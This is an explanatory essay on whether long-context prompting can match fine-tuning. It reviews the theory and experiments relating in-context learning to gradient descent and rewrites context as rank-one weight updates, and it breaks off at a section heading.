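# Can long-context prompting reach every behavior that fine-tuning can?

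## What it means for a prompt to reach a fine-tuned behavior

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which produces a pretrained model that is good at many things. They then have two main ways to adapt it to a particular task, such as answering a bank's customers or refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning continues the training and changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and puts instructions or worked examples into the model's context, the text it takes as input.

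Prompting used to be limited because only a few examples would fit. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, note that some context windows now reach millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They treat context and weights as alternative carriers of the same information about a task, which raises the question of whether a long enough prompt can do everything that fine-tuning can. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search within the set of behaviors that a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. This is true, but it leaves open how large the set is. If the pretrained model's set already contains nearly everything that fine-tuning could produce, changing it hardly matters.

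### The model as a distribution

Write x for the input and y for the output. The model produces y one token at a time, so the probability of the whole output is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form with a stop token as the last factor, so ending the output also has a probability. A *behavior* is the distribution over outputs that a model gives for each input in a stated set. A model that answers "yes" 55% of the time therefore has a different behavior from one that answers "yes" 99% of the time, even though a test that records only the most likely answer would score them the same.

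Nearly every current language model is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns every token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, so any influence of a context on the answer has to pass through them. Three weight matrices in an attention layer turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

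Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. For a single position this means: take the dot product of its query with every key, divide by √d_k, and apply the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. The scores become positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In a language model a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so each position draws only on itself and on what came before. After the last layer, another softmax turns scores over the vocabulary into next-token probabilities.

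When a context c precedes x, the keys and values at the context's positions don't depend on x, because of the mask. For x, the context therefore adds keys and values to every attention layer but leaves the weight matrices unchanged. The added positions contribute to each attention average and reduce the attention weight on the positions that were already there.

### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input and the output the developer wants for it. It raises the sum of log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) by gradient descent, which changes the model's weights in many small steps, each in the direction that increases the sum fastest. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the pretrained weights and ΔΦ is the change made by fine-tuning, with one entry for each weight in the model.

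Reinforcement learning needs no target outputs. The model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward r(x, y), and training changes the weights to increase the expected reward. The only "examples" are the answers the model wrote during training and their scores, which makes it harder to say what the equivalent prompt would be.

LoRA, a fine-tuning method from Hu and colleagues, keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W₀ + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough where the full rank was 12,288. At rank two, a square matrix of that size needs about 49,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. Some useful fine-tuning is therefore a small change, at least in this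 sense, which makes it less implausible that a prompt could imitate it.

### Changing the input

A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens that anyone can type. A soft prompt replaces them with real-valued vectors of the same size as the model's token vectors, and gradient descent tunes those vectors while the weights stay fixed. Prefix-tuning instead trains the keys and values separately in every attention layer. At equal length, each method can do at least what the previous one can, because the vectors of a hard prompt are one possible soft prompt, and any soft prompt produces keys and values that prefix-tuning could have chosen directly. The reverse does not hold. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, found that soft prompts push a network's internal activations into states that no hard tokens produce. A theorem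 about soft prompts therefore may not apply to text prompts.

Long-context prompting ordinarily means hard prompting. Its best-studied form is many-shot prompting, which fills the context with input-output pairs and then adds the new input. *AdapShot* (2026) puts the typical number of examples at hundreds to thousands. When examples or information in the input change a model's behavior without changing its weights, this is called in-context learning.

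### A definition of reach

Let p be the pretrained model and p′ the fine-tuned one. Fix a set of inputs X, a maximum prompt length L and an error ε. Prompting *reaches* the behavior of p′ on X if there is a context c of at most L tokens such that

d( p(· | c, x), p′(· | x) ) ≤ ε for every x in X

where d is a distance between probability distributions. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, uses total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It has a handy reading. If ε is 0.01, then for any class of outputs one cares to name (refusals, say, or answers in French) the two models' probabilities differ by at most one percentage point.

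Matching a fine-tuned model's output distribution is a demanding standard when outputs are long, because small differences at each token can add up. If the next-token distributions of the prompted and fine-tuned models never differ by more than δ in total variation distance, their distributions over n-token outputs differ by at most nδ. With δ = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is 1, which any two distributions satisfy, so close agreement on each token does not guarantee close agreement over the whole output.

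A single prompt c has to work for every input x, and this order of quantifiers matters more than the choice of distance. If the prompt could vary with the input, anyone who knew the right answer could write it into the prompt, and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. Yu and colleagues also require one prompt for all the queries of a task, but their test of success is looser because it only requires the average of −log p(yᵢ | c, xᵢ) over a finite list of pairs to stay below a threshold. This measures the probability of one listed answer per query, not the whole distribution.

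L is a maximum, so raising it only adds prompts to choose from and never shrinks reach. But a particular prompt can get worse as it gets longer. In the experiments of *AdapShot*, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Yu and colleagues prove that for any given transformer there is a length, relative to the answer, beyond which a prompt that produces an answer to one query produces it almost as readily for every other query with the same length and the same last token. This happens because the query's share of the attention gets too small to make a difference. Their theorem does not locate this length for any real model, and Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, saw accuracy keep rising past 2,000 examples on nearly every dataset they tried.

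### One string, one task, or everything

How hard it is to reach a target depends heavily on the target. If the target is a single output string, a prompt asking the model to copy it is often enough. That prompt is about as long as the string, and in general a much shorter one won't work. The reason is a counting argument, which Yu and colleagues make precise. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are at most (T + 1)ᵏ prompts of up to k tokens and Tⁿ strings of n tokens. Each prompt can make at most one string more likely than not. If k is well below n, there are more strings than prompts, so some strings have no prompt of up to k tokens that makes them more likely than not.

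Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested a harder version of the single-output target. For each Wikipedia passage of 8 to 32 tokens, a search algorithm looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The passage separates the prompt from the answer, which makes it awkward for the model to copy the answer from the prompt. When the target was the token that actually came next in the text, the search succeeded over 97% of the time on all three models. When the target was drawn uniformly from the model's full ranking of tokens by likelihood, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%. These figures are lower bounds, because a failed search does not show that no prompt exists. But they also come from the easier task of finding a separate prompt for each input, rather than one prompt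 for all inputs, and from greedy decoding, which considers only the top token. The paper lists control of the whole output distribution as an open problem.

The softmax already gives every string a positive probability, so showing that a prompt gives some output a nonzero chance doesn't help much. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) therefore examines whether a model can reach a given meaning almost surely.

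If the target is a single task, X might be all the messages that a bank's customers send, and p′ a model that sorts them under 77 headings. The context has to convey a rule that works even on messages nobody has written yet, but it doesn't have to reproduce what p′ does with inputs outside X, such as a request for a poem. Whether a prompt can do this seems to depend on the task. Genewein and colleagues distinguish target tasks that an ideal predictor can perform optimally with the right prompt from those that require a change of weights.

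The most demanding target is the whole distribution over all inputs. Training on bank messages may shift the model's poems a little, and a prompt that reaches p′ everywhere has to reproduce those side effects too. X also then includes inputs that tell the model to disregard everything above them. Prompts are vulnerable to these inputs in a way that weights are not, because the fine-tuned model has no text above the input to disregard. People who say that prompting can or cannot match fine-tuning may have different targets in mind. Most experiments measure accuracy on one task, which is a weaker target than reaching p′ even on that task, because two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

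### Any prompt, or the training examples as a prompt

People often confuse whether *any* prompt reaches the fine-tuned behavior with whether a prompt made of the *fine-tuning examples* does. If the examples fit within L and reach the behavior, then some prompt reaches it. But the examples may fail even when some other prompt works, since a clear instruction or an odd string found by a search algorithm might succeed where a thousand examples do not.

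The any-prompt question is about whether a suitable prompt exists, but that prompt may be of little practical use if it is hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a transformer has a good enough hard prompt for a task, of length polynomial in the length of the answers, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Anyone who could have fine-tuned on a set of examples already has those examples to use as a prompt. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) defines equivalence using such examples, with ε at zero. The pretrained model with the demonstrations placed before the input must give the same output as the model trained on them, for every input of the task.

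Putting the fine-tuning examples in the prompt may not always be enough, because one dataset does not determine one fine-tuned model. After a single pass with tiny steps, p′ barely differs from p, but after twenty passes with large steps, it may have memorized the dataset. A prompt that lists the examples once, in a given order, yields one distribution for each input. If two of these fine-tuned models are more than 2ε apart on some input, then by the triangle inequality that prompt misses at least one of them by more than ε. Other prompts might still reach each of them.

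Shen and colleagues draw a separate distinction between what holds for *some* transformer weights and what holds for the weights that pretraining actually produces. Researchers have proved that suitable transformers can approximate very broad classes of functions when only the prompt changes, but *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs depend on particular weights, which training is not guaranteed to find or even approximate. These proofs answer the any-prompt question only for specially built models, so a developer can't use them to predict what a thousand examples will do to a deployed pretrained model.

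### The argument for equivalence

The case that prompting can match fine-tuning usually comes in pieces, from different papers. Assembled, it goes like this:

1. A context acts on a model like a change to its weights.
2. That change follows the gradient of the loss on the examples in the context, just as fine-tuning does.
3. Long contexts can hold a whole training set.
4. So prompting reaches what fine-tuning reaches.

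*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weight change can exactly reproduce the effect of context on a transformer block's output. Removing the context and adding a suitable rank-one matrix to the weights of the next feed-forward layer leaves the output unchanged. This weight update is implicit because the model never computes the matrix. The update also depends on the token where the output is evaluated, and it generally differs between inputs, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that serves all inputs. Matching the output on each input separately therefore doesn't provide a single set of new weights that works for all of them.

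The claim about gradients goes back to work such as *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which proposed understanding in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". Its derivation drops the softmax from the attention formula, and Shen and colleagues dispute the equivalence for real pretrained models. Even if a prompt reproduced a gradient step perfectly, it would match only one step of fine-tuning, which takes many and computes each at the weights produced by the previous one.

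Training sets often fit in a context window. Bertsch and colleagues worked with classification datasets of about 5,000 to 19,000 examples, at 20 to 30 tokens each. The bank messages come to roughly 270,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token window. Their one text-generation dataset, of summarized conversations, would take about 2.5 million tokens, too many for that window. Large instruction datasets and the transcripts of a long reinforcement learning run usually don't fit either.

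Sharma states as a theorem that, for any model produced by supervised fine-tuning and any ε above zero, there is a dataset size at which the pretrained model, prompted with the examples, comes within ε of the fine-tuned one in total variation on all inputs. The proof assumes unlimited context and computation, access to the fine-tuning data, and a pretrained model that is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right input. The last assumption is the main problem. Turing-completeness results for transformers show that suitable weights exist, but Sharma assumes that the weights produced by pretraining are among them. Even if they were, this would establish only that *some* prompt makes the pretrained model simulate the fine-tuned one. To show that a prompt listing the examples does so, the proof relies on the general tendency of in-context learning to infer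 a task from its demonstrations, with an error that shrinks as examples accumulate. This assumes that the pretrained model infers from the examples what fine-tuning would have learned from them, which is what the proof needs to show.

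## Whether in-context learning is gradient descent

The second step in the argument for equivalence is the claim that a context changes a model along the gradient of the loss on the context's examples, as fine-tuning does. This is exactly true in one simplified setting. With the right weights, a single attention layer without a softmax makes the same prediction as a small linear model after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. The claim is harder to show for language models, which have a softmax, dozens of layers and weights learned by predicting text.

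### One attention layer, one gradient step

Linear regression is the usual test case. A prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x_test whose y is missing. Each yᵢ is a linear function of xᵢ, and the function differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work it out from the examples. Gradient descent would start from a linear model y = W₀x and reduce the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

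One step of size η changes W₀ by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

and the prediction for the query becomes (W₀ + ΔW) x_test.

An attention layer can produce this prediction without changing any of its own weights, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed by construction. They drop the softmax, so each value counts in proportion to the raw dot product of its key with the query. This is called linear attention. Each example is one token vector with xᵢ on top and yᵢ below, and the query token supplies no key or value of its own. With a semicolon between the row for x and the row for y, the matrices are

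W_K = W_Q = [ I  0 ; 0  0 ]

W_V = [ 0  0 ; W₀  −I ]

P = (η/N) I

where P multiplies the layer's output before the layer adds it to the token. The keys and queries keep x and discard y. The value for example i is W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the error of the starting model on that example. The layer therefore adds (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀx_test) to the y-slot of the query token, which equals −ΔW x_test. That slot starts at −W₀x_test, so flipping the sign at the end gives (W₀ + ΔW) x_test.

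Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The gradient of the loss is ½[(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = −5, so one step moves the weight to 0.5, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 1.5. The attention layer gets there as follows:

| Example | Value (0·x − y) | Key × query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | −24 |

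The products sum to −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.05 gives −1.5, and flipping the sign gives 1.5.

The examples lie on the line y = 2x, so the right answer is 6, and one small step moves the prediction a quarter of the way there. K layers take K steps. The first layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each y with the part that the new weight leaves unexplained (2 becomes 1.5 and 4 becomes 3). A second layer of the same kind then brings the prediction to 2.625, the same value that a second step of gradient descent would give.

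Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, gave a more elaborate construction for full transformer layers. It takes a gradient step on one example at a time, using a fixed number of layers per step. They also showed that a transformer can update the exact solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) to include one more example, if its vectors are wide enough. Gradient descent was therefore already known to be only one of the algorithms a transformer could carry out.

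### What training finds

Hand-built weights show that a solution exists, but training might never find it. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression problems, mostly with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. Up to an arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices matched the hand-built ones, and averaging the two sets of weights did not raise the loss. The predictions also matched on inputs scaled differently from those in training, where both methods got worse together.

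Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that this is what one should expect. For one linear attention layer and normally distributed inputs, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that different directions get different step sizes. In a direction where the inputs have variance λᵢ, with n examples, the step size is

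1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

With many examples this approaches 1/λᵢ, which equalizes progress across directions. With few examples the second term makes the steps smaller, which guards against relying too heavily on limited data. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training by gradient descent reaches the optimum in this one-layer case. Ahn and colleagues have weaker results for deeper models. Beyond two layers, they show only that gradient-style solutions are critical points of the training loss, which need not be minima.

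In experiments, deeper models also behave differently from plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer and five-layer linear transformers that did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively. The models closely matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to even out the curvature of the loss. Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers on noiseless eight-dimensional problems. A 16-layer model's predictions were close to exact least squares and much further from one gradient step or one pass of gradient descent over the examples. At other depths and noise levels, other textbook methods fitted better, and very large models behaved like Bayesian predictors.

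An exact answer doesn't reveal how the model got it, because gradient descent also ends at the least-squares solution if it runs long enough. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, therefore looked at the speed. They trained GPT-2-style transformers, read off a prediction after each layer, and compared the sequence with two algorithms. One was gradient descent. The other was an iterative form of Newton's method, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With the inputs stacked in a matrix X and S = XᵀX, it improves an estimate M of the inverse of S:

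Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − Mₖ S Mₖ, with weights wₖ = Mₖ Xᵀy

For the two examples above, S is 5 and Xᵀy is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, and each iteration squares the relative error. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 takes 17 steps to get as close from the same start. In one dimension, a better step size fixes this (0.4 reaches 2 in one step), but with many dimensions of unequal variance, no single step size works well for all of them.

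The transformers converged at a similar rate to Newton's method, with each middle layer making about as much progress as three iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The transformers also handled badly scaled problems on which gradient descent is slow. These results are good evidence that deep models trained on regression don't use plain gradient descent. They are weaker evidence against gradient methods in general, since Fu and colleagues note a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can mimic the Newton iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly. GD++ already corrects for curvature, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the algorithm.

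Both accounts assume that the trained network runs a general-purpose algorithm, which should work on linear data from any distribution. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least-squares problems is brittle when the targets come from a new distribution, while gradient descent is not. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports near-perfect performance on the training distribution but an abrupt collapse under a moderate shift, where least squares stays exact or degrades smoothly. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes small trained transformers that reach the least-squares estimate without gradient steps, mainly through layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size. These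 networks seem to learn a procedure fitted to their training problems, which agrees with a textbook algorithm on those problems but may differ from it on others.

### Putting the softmax back

The exact construction needs linear attention, which standard language models don't use. With the softmax, the scores of 3 and 6 in the worked example become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95 (ignoring the √d_k factor), and the layer returns a weighted average of the labels 2 and 4, about 3.9. Doubling the query to 6 doubles the linear layer's output from 1.5 to 3, but raises the softmax average only from about 3.9 to almost 4. No query can raise that average above 4.

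A rival to the gradient-descent account describes in-context learning as kernel smoothing, in which the model predicts an average of the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the query. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. For a single layer, the two accounts can coincide. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that one gradient step from a starting weight of zero predicts, up to a constant, the similarity-weighted sum of labels Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_test), where k is the dot product or some other kernel. They argue that the accounts differ when there are more layers, because later layers can correct the errors of earlier ones.

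In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer softmax attention models with several heads (attention computations that run in parallel within a layer). The heads split into two groups whose attention scores are very small and opposite in sign. For small scores the exponential is nearly a straight line, so each head returns the average label plus a small term proportional to the query. Subtracting one group from the other cancels the average label and leaves approximately a gradient step with the means of the data removed. A model with a single head can't do this subtraction and instead learns a kernel smoother, which predicts less accurately. Softmax divides by a sum over the examples, so the trained model adapts to prompts longer than those in training, whereas linear attention needs an explicit factor that depends on the number of examples.

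Classification is closer to what language models do, and Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the construction to it. For inputs of length one, a softmax layer can compute the class scores

c · Σᵢ yᵢ exp(xᵢᵀx_q / σ²) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢᵀx_q / σ²)

where x_q is the query, yᵢ marks the class of example i, and c and σ are constants. The numerator is one gradient step on the classification loss for a kernel model that starts at zero. The denominator acts as a step size. Their trained one-layer models behaved in line with this formula. But the denominator contains the query, so every query gets its own step size, smaller when many examples lie nearby. No single gradient step of the usual kind reproduces this for all queries.

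How much the softmax matters depends on the data. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), the training of a softmax layer on regression problems can be compared to that of a linear layer as the prompt gets long, which would make the older theory more relevant to long contexts. That analysis follows earlier work on linear regression, where the examples are usually independent of each other, and text isn't like that. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let neighboring examples resemble each other. When the query is unrelated to the examples, a correlated prompt of ℓ examples performs like an independent one of length

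ℓ_eff = ((1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)) · ℓ

where ρ is the noise variance and k₂ measures the correlation, with 1 for none. At k₂ = 3 and no noise, 300 examples are worth 100. When the query also resembles the examples just before it, softmax attention improves far more than linear attention, and the theory of linear attention doesn't capture this gain.

Nearly all these results about softmax training concern a single layer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) lists only two exceptions, both about discrete causal graphs. So even for regression, what we know about deep softmax models comes mostly from experiments.

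### Models pretrained on text

For their claim that GPT models fine-tune implicitly, Dai and colleagues also start from linear attention. They split the attention output for a query vector q into two parts:

W_ZSL q + Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ q

W_ZSL stands for what the layer does without examples, and the x′ᵢ are the vectors of the example tokens. The sum has the same form as a gradient update to a linear layer, which is a sum of error signals multiplied by inputs, but here the value vector W_V x′ᵢ takes the place of the error signal. Dai and colleagues call this vector a "meta-gradient" by analogy, and they do not specify a loss of which it is the gradient. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the value vector is an error because they chose W_V to make it one, but the algebra does not guarantee this for a pretrained model.

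The weight of the claim therefore rests on experiments. Dai and colleagues took two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights and gave each up to 32 examples from six classification datasets, once as a prompt and once as training data. They kept the fine-tuning close to the theory by training only the key and value matrices, for one step per example, in the order of the prompt. Three measurements favored the equivalence:

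- Of the test cases that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also got 86% right on the smaller model and 89% on the larger.
- Prompting and fine-tuning moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 and 0.23, against almost zero for random changes.
- The attention weights under prompting were closer to those of the fine-tuned model than to those of the original, with similarity rising from 0.34 to 0.44 on the smaller model.

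The first result is less impressive than it looks. On SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentiment, the prompted 1.3-billion-weight model recovered 92% of the cases that fine-tuning fixed, but it was right 93% of the time overall, so this is about what its accuracy alone would suggest. On some other datasets, this share exceeds the model's accuracy. But the measure leaves out cases that prompting gets right and fine-tuning gets wrong, and on SST-2 the fine-tuned model was right only 74% of the time.

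In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the measurements on the smaller model and found that the similarity scores had been inflated. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output vector to length one before subtracting the vector for the model without examples. After this scaling, the shared starting vector no longer cancels, so unrelated changes look similar. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes, each with a squared length three times that of the starting vector, get a score of 0.25, higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

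They then ran the same test on a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn in context, so its score shows how much similarity comes from the architecture alone. On SST-2 the untrained model scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05, and the untrained model scored at least as high on four of the five datasets. On a corrected measure of changes in attention, the trained model scored much higher on one dataset, moderately higher on two and about the same on the other two. I don't think either set of scores shows much similarity.

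Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to expect a mismatch, which they call layer causality. When a model reads a prompt, the effect on a given layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient for that layer also passes back through all the later ones. They tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own early guess at the next token, with no information from later layers. This improved the match, but it was still weak, with average similarity rising from 0.10 to 0.17 for the output changes and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention changes.

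More generally, Shen and colleagues dispute that pretraining on text produces weights that carry out gradient descent, for any well-defined task. The constructions show only that such transformer weights exist. The trained regression models saw only sequences of regression problems in the same format as the test, so their results are weak evidence about an ability that emerges from pretraining on web text.

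Part of their case is that the construction requires much sparser matrices than those in real models. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, each token vector has 4,096 entries. Stacking an x and a y of that size makes W_K a square matrix of width 8,192 in which only 4,096 of 67 million entries are nonzero, a sparsity of over 99.99%. The density of the real matrices rules out the construction's matrices as written, but von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices matter. Rotating the keys and queries together leaves every score unchanged and fills in half of W_K, and rotating the token vectors as well can fill in the rest. Dense matrices can therefore perform the same computation in other coordinates. Shen and colleagues also object that the factor η/N in P changes with the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none.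 The result from He and colleagues partly answers this, since the softmax does the dividing itself.

Shen and colleagues' argument from order is harder to rebut. If prompting with examples is equivalent to a training algorithm, then shuffling the examples must change the outputs of both in the same way. A gradient step on the average loss doesn't depend on order, but when Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied considerably. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used this version. But Shen and colleagues had also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two standard training methods that depend on order, and prompting was still significantly more sensitive to order than either. This excludes exact equivalence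 with the methods they tested. Because they used only eight examples, it doesn't establish how large the gap would be in many-shot prompting with a thousand.

They also directly compared the output distributions of prompted and fine-tuned models on four datasets, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned for 200 passes at several learning rates, and in some runs trained only the value matrix of a single layer. The ten most likely next tokens under prompting overlapped less with those of any fine-tuned model than with those from the same prompt in a different order. This result is limited evidence because fine-tuned models from different learning rates and stages of training also mostly overlapped little with each other, so the prompt had no single fine-tuned model to match.

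Later models show the same gap. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion weights. The internal activations were fairly similar in the first and last layers but diverged in the middle, where one would expect the model to process the examples as a set. The models' confidence also differed, even when accuracy was similar. With four examples from the news dataset AG News, Qwen3-4B was right 30% of the time when prompted and 28% when fine-tuned, but the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.13 when prompted and 0.52 when fine-tuned.

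Mishra and colleagues then trained LoRA weights to reproduce the activations that the examples produce when they are in the prompt. With four examples from SST-2, this alone gave 83% accuracy, close to the prompted model's 85%, while ordinary fine-tuning gave 65%. So a small change to the weights can nearly match a prompt, at least on accuracy, but ordinary training on the same examples didn't produce that change. If the prompt had acted as implicit fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning would have matched the prompted model's accuracy.

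*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, using prompts that contain a model's earlier answers with their scores. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that, with specific weight matrices, attention can weight the examples by their scores when summing them, much as the REINFORCE algorithm weights its updates by reward. In tests on several language models, the outputs shifted toward the high-scoring examples, and attention weights correlated strongly with the scores. But a model that simply imitates the best answers in its prompt would produce both results. Like the older claim in 2023, this one rests on a construction for chosen weights and suggestive correlations in real models.

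### What survives of the second step

For one linear attention layer trained on regression, the second step has been proved, with preconditioning. For one softmax layer it holds approximately, sometimes with a step size that varies by query. Deep transformers trained on regression reach the same solutions by faster methods, and seem to do so reliably only on the kind of data they trained on. For models pretrained on text, in-context learning is very unlikely to be generally equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues concede that their "any task" version of the claim may be too strong to be a fair target, and they couldn't test every subset of weights that might serve as the small model. A narrower equivalence, for some tasks or some numbers of examples, remains an open question.

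Even if a narrower version of the claim held, it might not be enough for the argument, because "gradient descent" means different things in the constructions and in fine-tuning. In the constructions, the model that learns is a small linear or kernel model represented in the transformer's activations. In the worked example, it has one weight. Fine-tuning takes the gradient with respect to the transformer's own weights, through all its layers. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction in which a transformer simulates the training of another, smaller transformer, but add that nothing indicates that real models do this. The exact implicit weight updates of Dherin and colleagues don't remove the difference either. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) writes them as gradient steps on a specially defined "trace loss", and they still differ from query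 to query.

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, extra examples in the prompt add terms to the sum in each gradient step, like a larger training batch, but the number of steps stays at one per layer. A model with 100 such layers takes 100 steps whether the prompt has ten examples or ten thousand. This hardly matters for least squares, because Newton-like layers reach the minimum quickly. But no one has found a similar shortcut for fine-tuning a large network inside a forward pass, and the result of fine-tuning depends on how long it runs.

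Prompting might still reach every behavior that fine-tuning can, even if in-context learning isn't gradient descent, because different algorithms can produce the same output. Newton's method and gradient descent, for example, both arrive at a weight of 2. If reading examples were a form of fine-tuning, a prompt containing the training set would automatically make the model imitate its fine-tuned version. Without that equivalence, researchers have to check whether it does for each model and task.

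## How a context can be rewritten as a change to the weights

The first step of the argument for equivalence is that a context acts on a model like a change to its weights. This step is better supported than the second, because the rank-one update of Dherin and colleagues is exact. The proof takes a few lines of linear algebra, which also show why the result can't establish the rest of the argument.

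### The rank-one formula

Take a single transformer block and leave out its finer details for now. An attention layer produces a vector at the query token, and a feed-forward layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W before doing anything else with it. Let a be the attention output without the context and a + δ the output with it, so that δ is the change the context makes. The feed-forward layer starts from Wa in the first case and from W(a + δ) in the second. To get the second result from a alone, one needs a matrix ΔW that satisfies

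(W + ΔW) a = W (a + δ)

which simplifies to ΔW a = W δ. Many matrices do this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this matrix by a gives W δ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The matrix has rank one because it is one column times one row. The only condition is that a is not zero. Everything after W receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same.

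For example, let W be the identity matrix and a = (1, 0), and suppose the attention output with the context is (1, 1). Then δ = (0, 1). With a semicolon between rows, the formula gives

ΔW = [ 0  0 ; 1  0 ] and W + ΔW = [ 1  0 ; 1  1 ]

and the new matrix sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), as required. The condition ΔW a = W δ fixes only the first column of ΔW, because a = (1, 0) picks out that column. The second column could hold any numbers at all. The formula puts zeros there because that makes the matrix smallest.

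The derivation does not depend on how attention computes δ. Dherin and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the attention layer is replaced with a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

### Real transformer blocks

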